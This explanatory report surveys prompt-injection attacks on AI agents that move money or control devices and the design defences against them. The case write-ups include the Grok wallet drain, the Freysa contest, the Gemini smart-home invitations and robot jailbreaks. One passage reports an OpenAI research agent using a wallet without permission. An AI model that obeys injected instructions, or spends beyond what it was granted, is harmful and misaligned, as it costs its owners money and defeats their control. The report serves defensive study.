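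These claims are Codewall's own, and nobody had independently verified them when The Decoder reported them. If they are accurate, the persuasion failed, but Codewall's agent had already gained full administrator access to a company's account through four ordinary software flaws, including a missing check on the new user's role. Jack & Jill fixed the flaws soon after Codewall reported them.

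## Has anyone moved money or operated devices this way?

In May 2026 an attacker used a social media post to take roughly $150,000 to $200,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet belonging to xAI's chatbot Grok. In early 2025 researchers used calendar invitations to make Google's assistant open a window and switch on a boiler.

Few cases are as well supported as these two. A confirmed loss shows that an attack worked on someone who hadn't agreed to it. A demonstration on a real product shows that the product could fail, and a laboratory experiment shows that a model could fail when using tools the researchers supplied. Hostile text on a web page shows only that someone is attempting an attack.

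### A prize fund guarded by a model

The best-known early transfer happened in a contest, so the organisers had accepted that they might lose the money. On 22 November 2024 they released Freysa, an agent that controlled a prize fund. Willison (2024) explains in *0xfreysa/agent* that anyone could pay to send Freysa a message, and that it had a tool that could transfer the fund to the sender and end the game. Bitcoinist reports that Freysa was instructed not to transfer money under any circumstances. Most of each losing player's fee went into the fund, and the price of a message kept rising.

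The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players made 482 attempts. The last attempt won $47,316.05, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. The winner convinced Freysa that the function for releasing the prize was also the one for accepting incoming money, then offered a $100 donation. Freysa called the function to accept the donation, which sent the whole fund to the player.

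Freysa refused 481 times, then lost all its funds on the next message. Only the model's judgement protected the money, because the organisers had given it a rule and a tool that could break the rule, with no separate check on the tool's use. They had also published the system prompt and source code, so players could study the tool before they wrote to Freysa.

The fee gave Freysa some protection. If a message costs *c*, the prize is *V* and the chance of success is *p*, an attempt pays on average only when

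$$p > \frac{c}{V}$$

The last message cost $449.22, so a player needed about a 0.95% chance of winning to break even. The stranger who emails the household assistant pays almost nothing. If an email costs a tenth of a cent and the account holds $8,000, one success in eight million emails is enough to break even.

### The Grok wallet

Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing ordinary sentences, including in posts on the social network X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok has an X account, so it had a wallet too.

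According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, somebody posted a message in Morse code on 4 May 2026, and Grok translated it into plain English in a public reply. The translation was an instruction to Bankr's agent, Bankrbot, which treated the reply as a valid command and sent 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB to the attacker.

Estimates of the tokens' value range from about $150,000 (BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*) to about $204,000 (Crowdfund Insider's *DeFi and Crypto Ecosystem Faces Considerable Threats from Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The Crowdfund Insider article calls the incident the first documented prompt injection to drain a live wallet.

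The transfer appears on a public blockchain, so there is little doubt it happened. The explanation for it is less certain, because the original post has disappeared and CryptoSlate relied on other posts, including those of Bankr's developer. Two public registers also list the case but add little independent evidence, because the summary in OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) is AI-generated and the AI Incident Database entry collects two reports.

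Translating Morse code is harmless, so Grok's safety training gave it no obvious reason to refuse. The more serious mistake was that Bankr treated anything an account posted as authorized by its owner. Grok posts text that strangers ask it to write, so in practice anyone who could get it to repeat an order could spend from its wallet.

Bankr's developer, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said an earlier version of the agent ignored Grok's replies to prevent one model from passing injected instructions to another. The latest rewrite lacked this block. Bankr has since added a stronger one and pointed owners to a setting that stops the agent from acting on X replies. Its documentation also describes lists of approved recipients, which would have stopped the payment regardless of the post's wording, provided that the attacker couldn't add to the list.

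The attacker may also have increased the wallet's permissions beforehand. A digital membership token in the wallet reportedly unlocked wider transfer rights. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent the token as a gift, while CryptoSlate says only that the attacker had identified the token in the wallet before the incident. If BeInCrypto is right, an outsider could widen an agent's authority by sending it a token, and a permissions check made before the token arrived would not have revealed the wider rights.

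0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the rest with DRB's holders. The remaining 20% is worth $31,000 to $40,000 by CryptoSlate's valuation. No bank can reverse a blockchain payment, so a less cooperative attacker could have kept everything.

### Cases that only look similar

Some thefts from AI agents have little to do with persuasion. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* discusses a theft from AIXBT, a cryptocurrency agent, by an attacker who had a valid login to the agent's control dashboard. Better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have helped, because the attacker could have changed the agent's code or settings instead.

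An agent can also misspend money without an attacker. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that an internal OpenAI research model needed tokens to test a trading app, failed to get free ones, and used a funded wallet without permission. The app ran on a test network, where tokens have little real value. The remedy is much the same as for a hostile email, which is to require more than a model's request before funds leave the wallet.

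### Tests on wallets and a bank

x402warden's *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher made an agent send tokens without permission. AgentKit is a toolkit from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase for agents with wallets. The agent also granted effectively unlimited approvals, which are standing permissions, enforced by the blockchain, that let somebody else withdraw tokens later.

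The toolkit had no built-in step for a person to confirm the action. The researcher says that Coinbase validated the report, and backs the claim with transactions on a test network. The report is therefore good evidence of a flaw in the toolkit as configured for the test, but not that anyone lost money.

Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a different kind of failure at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. In a test, they sent a customer €0.02 with hostile instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the bank's assistant read the description and showed a phishing message inside the bank's app.

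The injection itself did not trigger a payment. The assistant's permissions that were useful to a thief were reading transactions and speaking to the customer in the bank's name, so the customer would still have had to fall for the message. This account comes from Blue41, a security company that worked with Bunq and has a commercial interest in such findings. Still, the test shows that a stranger can put text in front of a financial assistant for €0.02 per customer, so reaching 10,000 customers would cost €200.

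PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten leading models bypassed spending policies set by the user and lifted the spending caps in a late-2026 laboratory test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale. Many owners would rely on such policies as a safeguard. The household assistant that can edit its own $200 limit has the same weakness.

### Payment instructions on web pages

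In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten hostile texts that the company's researchers found on live websites. Two concern money. One, hidden in a page's code, contained step-by-step instructions for any agent reading the page to send $5,000 through PayPal. The other used a page's metadata to direct agents to a donation link on Stripe, a payments company.

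Neither text relies on much information about its victim, so any agent that browses the web and has access to a suitable payment account could, in principle, follow it. Sewani writes that every case ends with a real-world action, but the post doesn't document any agent obeying or any payment going through. Several of the other texts look more like jokes or protests, including an instruction to write a poem about corn.

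Google ran a much larger search, using a public archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for known phrases, had Gemini classify the matches, and checked the final results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, text meant to keep agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Google's post describes no payment instructions, so Forcepoint is the only source for those.

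Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, but considered most of them unsophisticated. It gives no totals, so the rise could be from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media, where the attack on Grok's wallet took place. Blaze Media's *Scammers are now using AI chatbots for financial extortion* (2026) describes similar instructions on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, where the description of one community included an instruction for visiting agents to send cryptocurrency to a particular wallet. The article does not report any losses.

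The security company Zscaler went further and tested whether planted text would work. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, its researchers found a site offering a fake programming library. Hidden text told agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. The researchers then gave an agent a browser and a payment tool in an isolated test environment, and ran it on 26 models. Four made the payment:

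- Llama 3.3 70B Instruct
- Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct
- Gemini 3 Flash
- Gemini 2.5 Pro

One text therefore worked on models from two developers, or about 15% of the models tested. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. This suggests that no agent paid the advertised price, though agents could have paid a different amount or sent money to another wallet.

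Zscaler suspects that the attacker chose fees of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. A limit of $200 a day would not stop a $5 payment to a thief. If 100,000 agents each paid $5 once, the thief would collect $500,000 and few owners would notice. Requiring owners to approve each new payee would stop payments of any size.

### Calendar invitations and a smart home

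Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need*, attacked Google's Gemini assistant on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They used their own accounts and recorded the results on video. In the smart-home attacks, they put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the victim later asked Gemini about upcoming events and then thanked it for the answer, Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights.

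Google had built a safeguard against this. Gemini uses separate agents for the calendar and the home, and a central model, the orchestrator, decides which one to run. The calendar agent couldn't call the home agent. But it passed its output, including the invitation's title, to the orchestrator, and the title led the orchestrator to call the home agent on a later turn. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, a search agent got a lock agent to open a door by a similar route.

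*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of such attacks, applies the term "privilege escalation" to the step in which the text gets the model to adopt a new role. No permission changed in Google's system, because the owner had already connected Gemini to the devices.

The texts for the window and the boiler had almost the same structure but different device commands. An attacker needed the victim's email address, a calendar that accepted the invitation, and a home with a matching device. Sending the invitation to more people would have taken little extra work. But the texts relied on how Gemini arranged its tools, so they would probably have needed changes to work on another company's assistant.

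Nassi and colleagues' videos show that the smart-home attacks could work, but the researchers don't give success rates, so Gemini may have carried out the commands nearly every time or only occasionally. They rated 73% of the threats they studied as high risk or worse, although the individual ratings they list come to 10 of 14, or 71%. Google Home can control locks, but they didn't report unlocking a door.

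Nassi and colleagues reported the problem to Google on 22 February 2025. In a response included in their paper, Google says that before the researchers published, it added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that detect injections. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes its defences more fully. The researchers write that these measures were ineffective or not in place when they ran their tests.

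Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, which is hard to reconcile with videos of a window opening. It also said it had tested the new defences extensively, but gave no results. The researchers estimate that a combination of defences would reduce the risks to medium or lower, but they based this on a scoring method, not on new attacks against the repaired product. Google doesn't claim a permanent fix. Writing for the company in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says this isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

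### Robots

A robot can do more than a window because it can move around a room and push, carry or hit things. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues tested three systems in which a language model plans a machine's actions.

| System | Language model | What the researchers could access |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, for self-driving cars | Nvidia's Dolphins | The whole model |
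| Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath | GPT-4o | Part of the system |
| Go2, a robot dog from Unitree | GPT-3.5 | Only its inputs and outputs |

RoboPAIR uses one language model to rewrite a harmful request until the robot's model complies. It also checks that the reply consists of commands the robot can run, since a reply in prose wouldn't move the robot. RoboPAIR often achieved a 100% success rate. Several fixed attack texts also worked well, so a user might not need to tailor the text to each request.

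The Go2 was already on sale, so that test was done on a real product. But the attackers had the same access as the robot's user. The experiments show that a user can turn such a robot to harmful purposes, and provide less evidence about whether a stranger could do so with an email.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (2025), Jones, Robey and colleagues studied a newer design, the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements, with no written plan in between. They adapted the automated search used to find the adversarial suffixes of 2023, and found that text added once, at the start of a task, could make commonly used models produce any movement in their range. The effect often lasted for many steps.

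A filter for harmful language is a poor defence against attacks on robot arms. Moving an arm 20 centimetres to the left is harmless in an empty room but dangerous beside somebody's head, and neither the attack text nor the movement command needs to mention harm. A controller that limits the arm's speed, force and reach can block the movement whatever the reason for the command.

### Was it ever one phrase for many products?

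None of these cases shows one phrase working across many deployed products. The table shows how widely each text could have been reused, the permission it relied on, and a check that would have stopped it.

| Case | Evidence | Reuse of the text | Permission used | Check outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa | Real money, in a contest | Written for one tool, though the trick could suit others | Transfer of the whole fund | Separate approval of the payout |
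| Grok's wallet | Confirmed loss | Possible on Bankr until it restored the block | Spending by X post | Approved recipients |
| Coinbase toolkit | Demonstration on a test network | Likely on agents with the same set-up | Transfers and token approvals | Confirmation by a person |
| Bunq | Demonstration on a real product | Likely with other customers | Reading payments, messaging the customer | Withholding strangers' text from the assistant |
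| Raised spending caps | Laboratory | Not established | Changing the cap | A cap that the agent can't edit |
| Forcepoint's payment texts | Found online, no known payment | Aimed at any paying agent | Saved payment accounts | Approval of new payees |
| Zscaler's website | Found online, then tested in a laboratory | Worked on 4 of 26 models | A cryptocurrency wallet | Approval of new payees |
| Gemini smart home | Demonstration on a real product | Likely in other homes with matching devices | Google Home controls | Confirmation on the owner's phone |
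| Robots with a language model | Laboratory, including one commercial robot | Some fixed texts worked on several tasks | Movement commands | Limits on where and how the robot moves |
| Vision-language-action models | Laboratory | Made by searching against a model | Direct control of movement | Limits on speed, force and reach |

Zscaler's website comes closest, but its four successes were in one test agent, not in products people use. In the 2026 injection competition, nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, again with simulated tools. The Burger King advertisement reached many homes at once, but through one company's speakers, and it only asked a question.

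The lack of a known case involving a household assistant is weak evidence that none has occurred. Outsiders could piece together the Bankrbot attack within hours because the order was a public post and the transfer was on a public blockchain. A fraudulent bank payment by a household assistant would leave no such public trail, and the owner might report it as ordinary fraud without connecting it to an email the assistant had read.

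## What design keeps a conversation from raising an agent's privileges?

The list of approved recipients that could have protected Grok's wallet works only if attackers can't add to it. No text in a conversation should be able to change an agent's permissions, whoever seems to have written it. Permissions should change only through separate software that checks who is making the change, such as the settings page of a banking app.

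Let $P_t$ be the set of permitted actions before message *t*, and let $a_t$ be any change that a logged-in person makes on the settings page at that point. The rule is then

$$P_{t+1} = g(P_t,\, a_t)$$

The message doesn't appear in the formula, so its wording can't affect the result.

The owner of the household assistant has to follow this rule too. If she types a request to raise her daily limit to $8,000, the assistant can open the settings page, but she has to log in and make the change herself. This is inconvenient, but the alternative is to let the model decide whether a message really comes from her, and models are easily fooled by text that imitates the owner.

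The rule stops an email from raising the limit, but an email could still get the assistant to spend money within the limit. So the software also has to check each use of a permission.

### Principles from 1975

Most of the necessary ideas are half a century old. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight design principles for shared computers, which it presents as warnings rather than absolute rules. Three apply directly to agents.

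Under least privilege, every program runs with only the privileges its job requires. An assistant summarising mail needs only to read the mail, so the payment tool should be disconnected until the owner asks for a payment. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong.

Complete mediation means checking that every access to every object is authorized. It requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, which the bank lacks when a payment request arrives from the assistant. An "always allow" button saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that do this, because the permission may have changed since the check.

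With fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets through something that should have been blocked, and nobody may notice. An injection detector works like a list of prohibitions because it allows whatever it doesn't recognise as an attack. Attackers who adapt to detectors usually get past them.

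Saltzer and Schroeder also saw that current permissions may not show everything a user could eventually do. To learn whether a user called O'Hara could ever open a certain file, they wrote, one must check whether he may change the file's permissions, then whether he may change who can change them, and so on. For an agent, *P* is what it can do now, and *P\** is everything it could bring about. To keep *P\** from growing beyond *P*, a designer has to store settings and saved approvals where the agent can't write to them. Any request the agent passes to another agent must also carry the restrictions of the original task.

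### How software outside the model checks a tool call

A policy check is ordinary software between the model and the tools. When the model writes a tool call, the check runs it, blocks it, or holds it until a person approves. For a payment by the household assistant, the check needs four pieces of information, and it should take none of them from the model's description of what happened.

1. It looks up who started the task, using the login on the phone or computer that sent the request. A name in the text doesn't count.
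2. It looks up which task is open and which tools that task may use.
3. It finds out where each argument of the call came from. For a payment, the most important argument is the account number.
4. It compares the amount with a limit and with a running total, both of which it stores itself.

The call goes through only if it passes all four checks. Suppose the owner has set a $200 daily limit and saved her plumber as a payee.

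| Request | Who asked | Task allows a payment? | Source of account number | Within the limit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the mail, which includes a stranger's demand for $150 | Owner | No | Stranger's email | Yes | Blocked |
| Pay the plumber $150 | Daughter | No, she may not start payments | Saved payee | Yes | Blocked |
| Pay today's plumbing bill of $150 | Owner | Yes | An email | Yes | Held for approval |
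| Pay the plumber $300 | Owner | Yes | Saved payee | No | Blocked |
| Pay the plumber $150 | Owner | Yes | Saved payee | Yes | Paid |

The stranger's demand fails in the first row however persuasive it is, because the check never reads it.

Identity and limits are routine for a programmer to handle. It is harder to establish which tools a task should allow and where a value came from. Someone or something has to translate "summarise the mail" into a list of permitted tools before the agent reads any mail. And once a model has read an email and written out an account number, no one can tell from the digits alone whether they came from the email or the owner.

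A cautious design can treat everything the model writes after reading an untrusted email as untrusted. David C recommends a simple version of this idea, which he found in an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to those of that party. If several people's text is in the context, the permitted actions are the ones that all of them could take:

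$$P_{\text{context}} = \bigcap_{i} P_i$$

The owner may read mail, pay bills and open the door, but a stranger may do none of these, so the intersection of their permissions is empty. After reading the stranger's email, the assistant can still finish its summary for the owner but can't use any privileged tool. This is very safe, but it also stops the assistant from paying a genuine bill that arrives by email.

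### CaMeL and the hostile email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, recovers some of the lost usefulness by splitting the work between two models. It builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" proposal. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how the parts fit together.

A planner model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools. When the plan needs information from an untrusted document, the interpreter gives the document to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The interpreter stores that model's answer as a variable and labels it with where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

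CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder, like Hardy, used that term for something more like a ticket that proved its holder's right to use a resource. CaMeL's labels instead describe a value's history, which the policy uses to determine what the agent may do with that value.

Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the new mail. The planner writes a program that fetches the messages, has the quarantined model summarise them and displays the result. The stranger's email reaches the quarantined model and may fool it completely. But that model can't call the payment tool and the program has no payment step, so the worst result is a misleading summary.

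The plan gives less protection when the owner does want to make a payment. If she asks the assistant to pay the plumbing bill that came today, the program might look like this:

```
mail = read_mail(today)
bill = quarantined_model("find the plumbing bill", mail)
pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

Now the program does contain a payment. If the stranger's email looks like a plumbing bill, the quarantined model may return the stranger's account number, and the interpreter will run the third line exactly as the planner wrote it. The labels have to stop this attack. The value `bill.account` is labeled as coming from an email, and the policy can require account numbers to come from the owner or her saved payees. The planner never saw the email, so it couldn't have copied the number into the plan without its label.

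*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts an agent's access to the system as a whole. If a sandbox lets the agent send email, hostile text can still get the agent to send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow one email and block another depending on where their contents came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because features such as flexible data types make it hard to prove in advance how information will flow through a plan.

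### FIDES and the price of protection

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system from Microsoft. Both systems use information-flow control, which labels data with its security properties for as long as a system holds it. The two usual kinds of label are integrity labels, which mark data as trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality labels, which mark it as public or secret (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026).

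FIDES can also label data with the people allowed to read it. If the owner and her daughter may read the family's travel bookings but only the owner may read the bank statement, then a text made from both gets the label

$$\{\text{owner, daughter}\} \cap \{\text{owner}\} = \{\text{owner}\}$$

so the assistant can't send it to the daughter. Integrity works the other way round. Everybody who may have contributed to either source may have influenced the result.

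FIDES differs from CaMeL mainly in that its planner chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a later tool call without reading the data. If the planner reads the data, its whole context becomes untrusted, and a policy blocks consequential actions such as payments.

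Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, using 97 ordinary tasks and 36 hostile ones in four simulated settings. An ordinary agent running on GPT-4o carried out 152 injections. FIDES with its policy checks switched off carried out 21, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and following the instructions inside. No injection succeeded against FIDES with the checks on, or against the ordinary agent once the researchers gave it labels and policy checks, so the checks provided the security. The share of tasks each design completed when not under attack shows that hiding data in variables mainly preserved usefulness.

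| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES cut average task completion across the four settings from about 84% to 50%. In banking, the agent lost nearly half its usefulness. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

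Other failures came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a model trained to reason at length. Both models are old by late 2026, so a current one would probably fail fewer tasks.

The zero excludes three successes that AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded against FIDES, which the researchers discounted after inspecting them. They also labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The result is good evidence that the software enforces its policies, but weaker evidence that a company would choose the right labels.

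### Six patterns and a rule of thumb

Many products don't need anything as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent takes in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each design restricts which tasks the agent can do.

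Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test that a designer can apply without choosing a particular architecture. It lists three properties:

- The agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent may have at most two of the three in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent must not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check must approve its actions.

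| Design | What it forbids | What an attacker can still do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Returning tool results to the model | Influence the choice from a fixed list, if the attacker can write the request | Any task not on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | Adding actions after reading untrusted data | Change the contents of a planned action | Choosing the next step from what the agent reads |
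| Map-reduce | Letting one document affect how the agent handles another | Misrepresent their own document | Tasks that need several documents read together |
| Dual LLM | Showing untrusted text to the model that has tools | Corrupt the text that the quarantined model returns | The planner works without seeing the data |
| Code-then-execute (includes CaMeL) | Actions outside the program | Change values, unless a policy blocks the call | The program has to foresee each case |
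| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's wording after turning it into a query | Influence the query itself | Replies that depend on the original wording |
| FIDES | Consequential actions based on untrusted data | Mislead the quarantined model within what the policy allows | Tasks that take their instructions from untrusted text |
| Rule of Two | All three properties in one session without approval | Cause lesser harms, such as a false summary | A missing ability, or frequent approvals |

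One assistant can use different design patterns for different tasks. An action selector is enough for the thermostat, because the owner needs only a few commands. Map-reduce works well for finding the month's bills. A separate model reads each email and reports only whether it contains a bill, so a hostile email can at most be added to the list of bills.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect planning in advance to limit an email and calendar assistant little, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a message contains. But the plan doesn't protect everything that goes into an action. If the owner asks the assistant to answer a hostile email, text in that email could get private information into the reply, perhaps encoded in invisible characters that the owner wouldn't see when reviewing the draft.

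The household assistant has all three of Meta's properties, since it reads strangers' mail, has access to a bank account and can send money. To satisfy the rule, its developer could use one session for mail, with no payment tool, and another for payments, with no access to mail. The separation fails if the mail session can save a note that the payment session reads, because the note carries the stranger's text into the payment session.

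Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule is harder to apply in less obvious cases. For example, a designer might not think of a thermostat as a sensitive system, and so let an agent that can read any web page also control the heating.

### Agents that use a screen

Labels and policies work best when each tool has a clear meaning. For example, a call to a payment tool specifies an amount and an account. But an agent that operates a computer through its screen only moves the mouse, clicks and types, and the same click can open a harmless tab or confirm a transfer. The agent also has to react to what appears on the screen, such as a login page or a cookie notice.

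Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to computer-use agents. The planner writes the whole program before the agent sees any of the screen, with a branch for each situation it can predict. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks, the protected agent kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest models.

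Text on the screen couldn't add an action to the plan, but it could influence which branch the agent took, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one attack, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan had a routine step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The researchers tried two checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and consulting a second model, but showed how an attacker could get around each. They concluded that any defence against branch steering would be probabilistic.

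Four of the same researchers took a different approach later that year. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, which checks the network request that each click sends. A click on a bank's website has no fixed meaning, but the resulting request contains the operation, the account and the amount. Before the agent sees any web page, COBRA gives each branch of the plan a list of permitted destinations and values. Ordinary software then compares every outgoing request with the list for the current branch. A branch's permissions expire when the agent moves to the next one.

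The researchers built a benchmark of 101 tasks, including bank transfers and changes to medication doses. On the 74 attack cases that every type of agent could attempt, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against a dual-LLM agent without such limits. None of the benchmark's 199 attack cases succeeded against COBRA, which wrongly blocked something in four of 138 harmless cases.

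Fixing the plan in advance therefore made little difference to branch steering, while limits on each branch stopped every attack. But Zingrillo and colleagues designed both the defence and the benchmark, and they counted an attack as successful when the harmful action broke the limits in force at that point. A harmful action within a badly chosen limit might not have counted.

COBRA reportedly kept 97% of the usefulness of a dual-LLM agent running the same models. The dual-LLM agent already loses some usefulness because it plans without seeing untrusted content, so the 3% drop isn't the full loss compared with an ordinary agent.

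COBRA's protection also depends on having an approved description of the website. Without one, it can restrict which sites the agent contacts but not what the agent does there. For example, it could keep an agent on the bank's site but couldn't distinguish a payment to the plumber from one to a thief.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Many people want an assistant because it can read something and work out what to do. No planner can write the full program in advance for a request like "deal with today's mail". Costa and colleagues found that the right sequence of actions depended on the data in about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks.

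Their answer is to let a little information through. The quarantined model reads the mail and may reply only with yes or no, or with one item from a fixed list, and the planner then chooses its next step. The tests of FIDES didn't include this feature. A choice among *k* options carries at most

$$\log_2 k \text{ bits}$$

so a yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which isn't enough room for an instruction or an account number. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to pay the plumber's usual $150 if a bill has arrived. A hostile email might turn a "no" into a "yes", but the money would go to the plumber's saved account. The owner might pay a bill she didn't owe, and the stranger would get nothing.

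This works when somebody can list the possible actions beforehand. If the owner tells the assistant to do whatever a letter asks, she gives her authority to the letter's author. CaMeL and FIDES can then refuse the task or ask her to approve each step, but they can't complete it safely on their own.

### When the owner asks for the harmful act

All the labels depend on treating the owner's request as trustworthy. But if a misleading summary says that the plumber has changed banks, she might ask the assistant to pay the new account. Her login is genuine, she asked for a payment, and the account number now comes from her own message. She may also paste in website text without realising that it contains instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that planning in advance doesn't help with instructions in the user's own prompt. Context minimisation can keep such text away from later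 steps, but only after it has influenced the first one.

This is partly ordinary fraud, since people without an assistant also fall for changed bank details. But the assistant can make it worse by presenting a stranger's claim in its own confident words. It would help if the summary clearly attributed the claim to an unknown sender, and if any payment to a new account were held for separate approval, even when the owner supplied the number. The daily limit also still applies, because a deceived owner can't raise it from inside the conversation.

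### Policies and labels that people have to get right

Someone has to write the policies. If they are too strict, the owner gets so many approval requests that she starts approving them without reading, but policies that are too loose let a thief steal without breaking them. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people make errors when they have to translate what they want to protect into a very different language. An owner can probably understand "ask me before paying anyone new", but she is unlikely to write a correct rule about the integrity labels of function arguments.

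COBRA has a model write the detailed limits before the agent reads anything untrusted. This saves work and prevents attackers from influencing the limits, but the model can still make a mistake. A household product needs strict rules for only a few actions, such as payments and unlocking doors, so its developer can write and test those rules by hand. An agent that can use any website needs far more rules.

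Labels can be wrong too. FIDES uses an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although one of them may have shared it more widely. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could mark a document as trusted after an injection detector has passed it, but they advise caution because anyone who fooled the detector would also get past the policy.

FIDES controls the data that goes into each tool call, but even with correct labels, an outsider who can see which calls the agent makes may learn something from the pattern. Suppose the quarantined model has access to a four-digit door code, and the assistant acknowledges an email only when that model answers "yes". A stranger who sent 14 suitably worded emails could, in principle, work out the code from which ones got a reply, because 14 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 16,384 possibilities, more than the 10,000 possible codes.

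Preventing this completely would mean blocking nearly every outgoing action after the agent reads anything private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. Least privilege is a less restrictive remedy in this example, since a model can sort mail without access to the door code.

### What official guidance recommends

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre favours the same general approach. In December 2025, David C wrote for the centre that developers should concentrate on safeguards that don't rely on a language model and that limit what the system can do. He links this advice to ETSI TS 104 223, a European standard for the security of AI systems. He also notes that OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the attacks that developers of language-model applications should consider.

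He accepts measures that make attacks harder, such as marking external text as data. He warns against lists of forbidden phrases because attackers can always reword their prompts, and he is suspicious of any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

His advice on monitoring addresses a weakness in policy checks. Attackers usually need several tries, so he recommends logging tool calls and investigating the ones that fail. A company that runs the policy check on its own servers could notice a thief testing texts on their own household assistant, because one account would repeatedly try to send money to a payee its owner never approved. The company could then investigate before the thief sends the email to anyone else.

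The remaining risk may still be too high for some systems, and David C says a language model may then be the wrong tool. A household could let its assistant summarise mail and control the heating but keep an ordinary key for the front door.

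## How should payments and device commands be authorised?

A policy check outside the model can hold a payment until the owner approves it, but the protection depends on how she approves. If she says or types "yes" to the assistant, the assistant has to pass her answer to the check. An assistant fooled by a stranger's email could report an approval she never gave, or use her approval of a plumber's bill to pay the stranger.

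### An approval that fits only one payment

A safer method keeps the assistant out of the approval. The bank shows the payee and the amount on the owner's phone, she approves with her fingerprint, and the phone sends her approval directly to the bank. The approval covers only that payment, so if the payee or the amount changes, the bank has to ask again.

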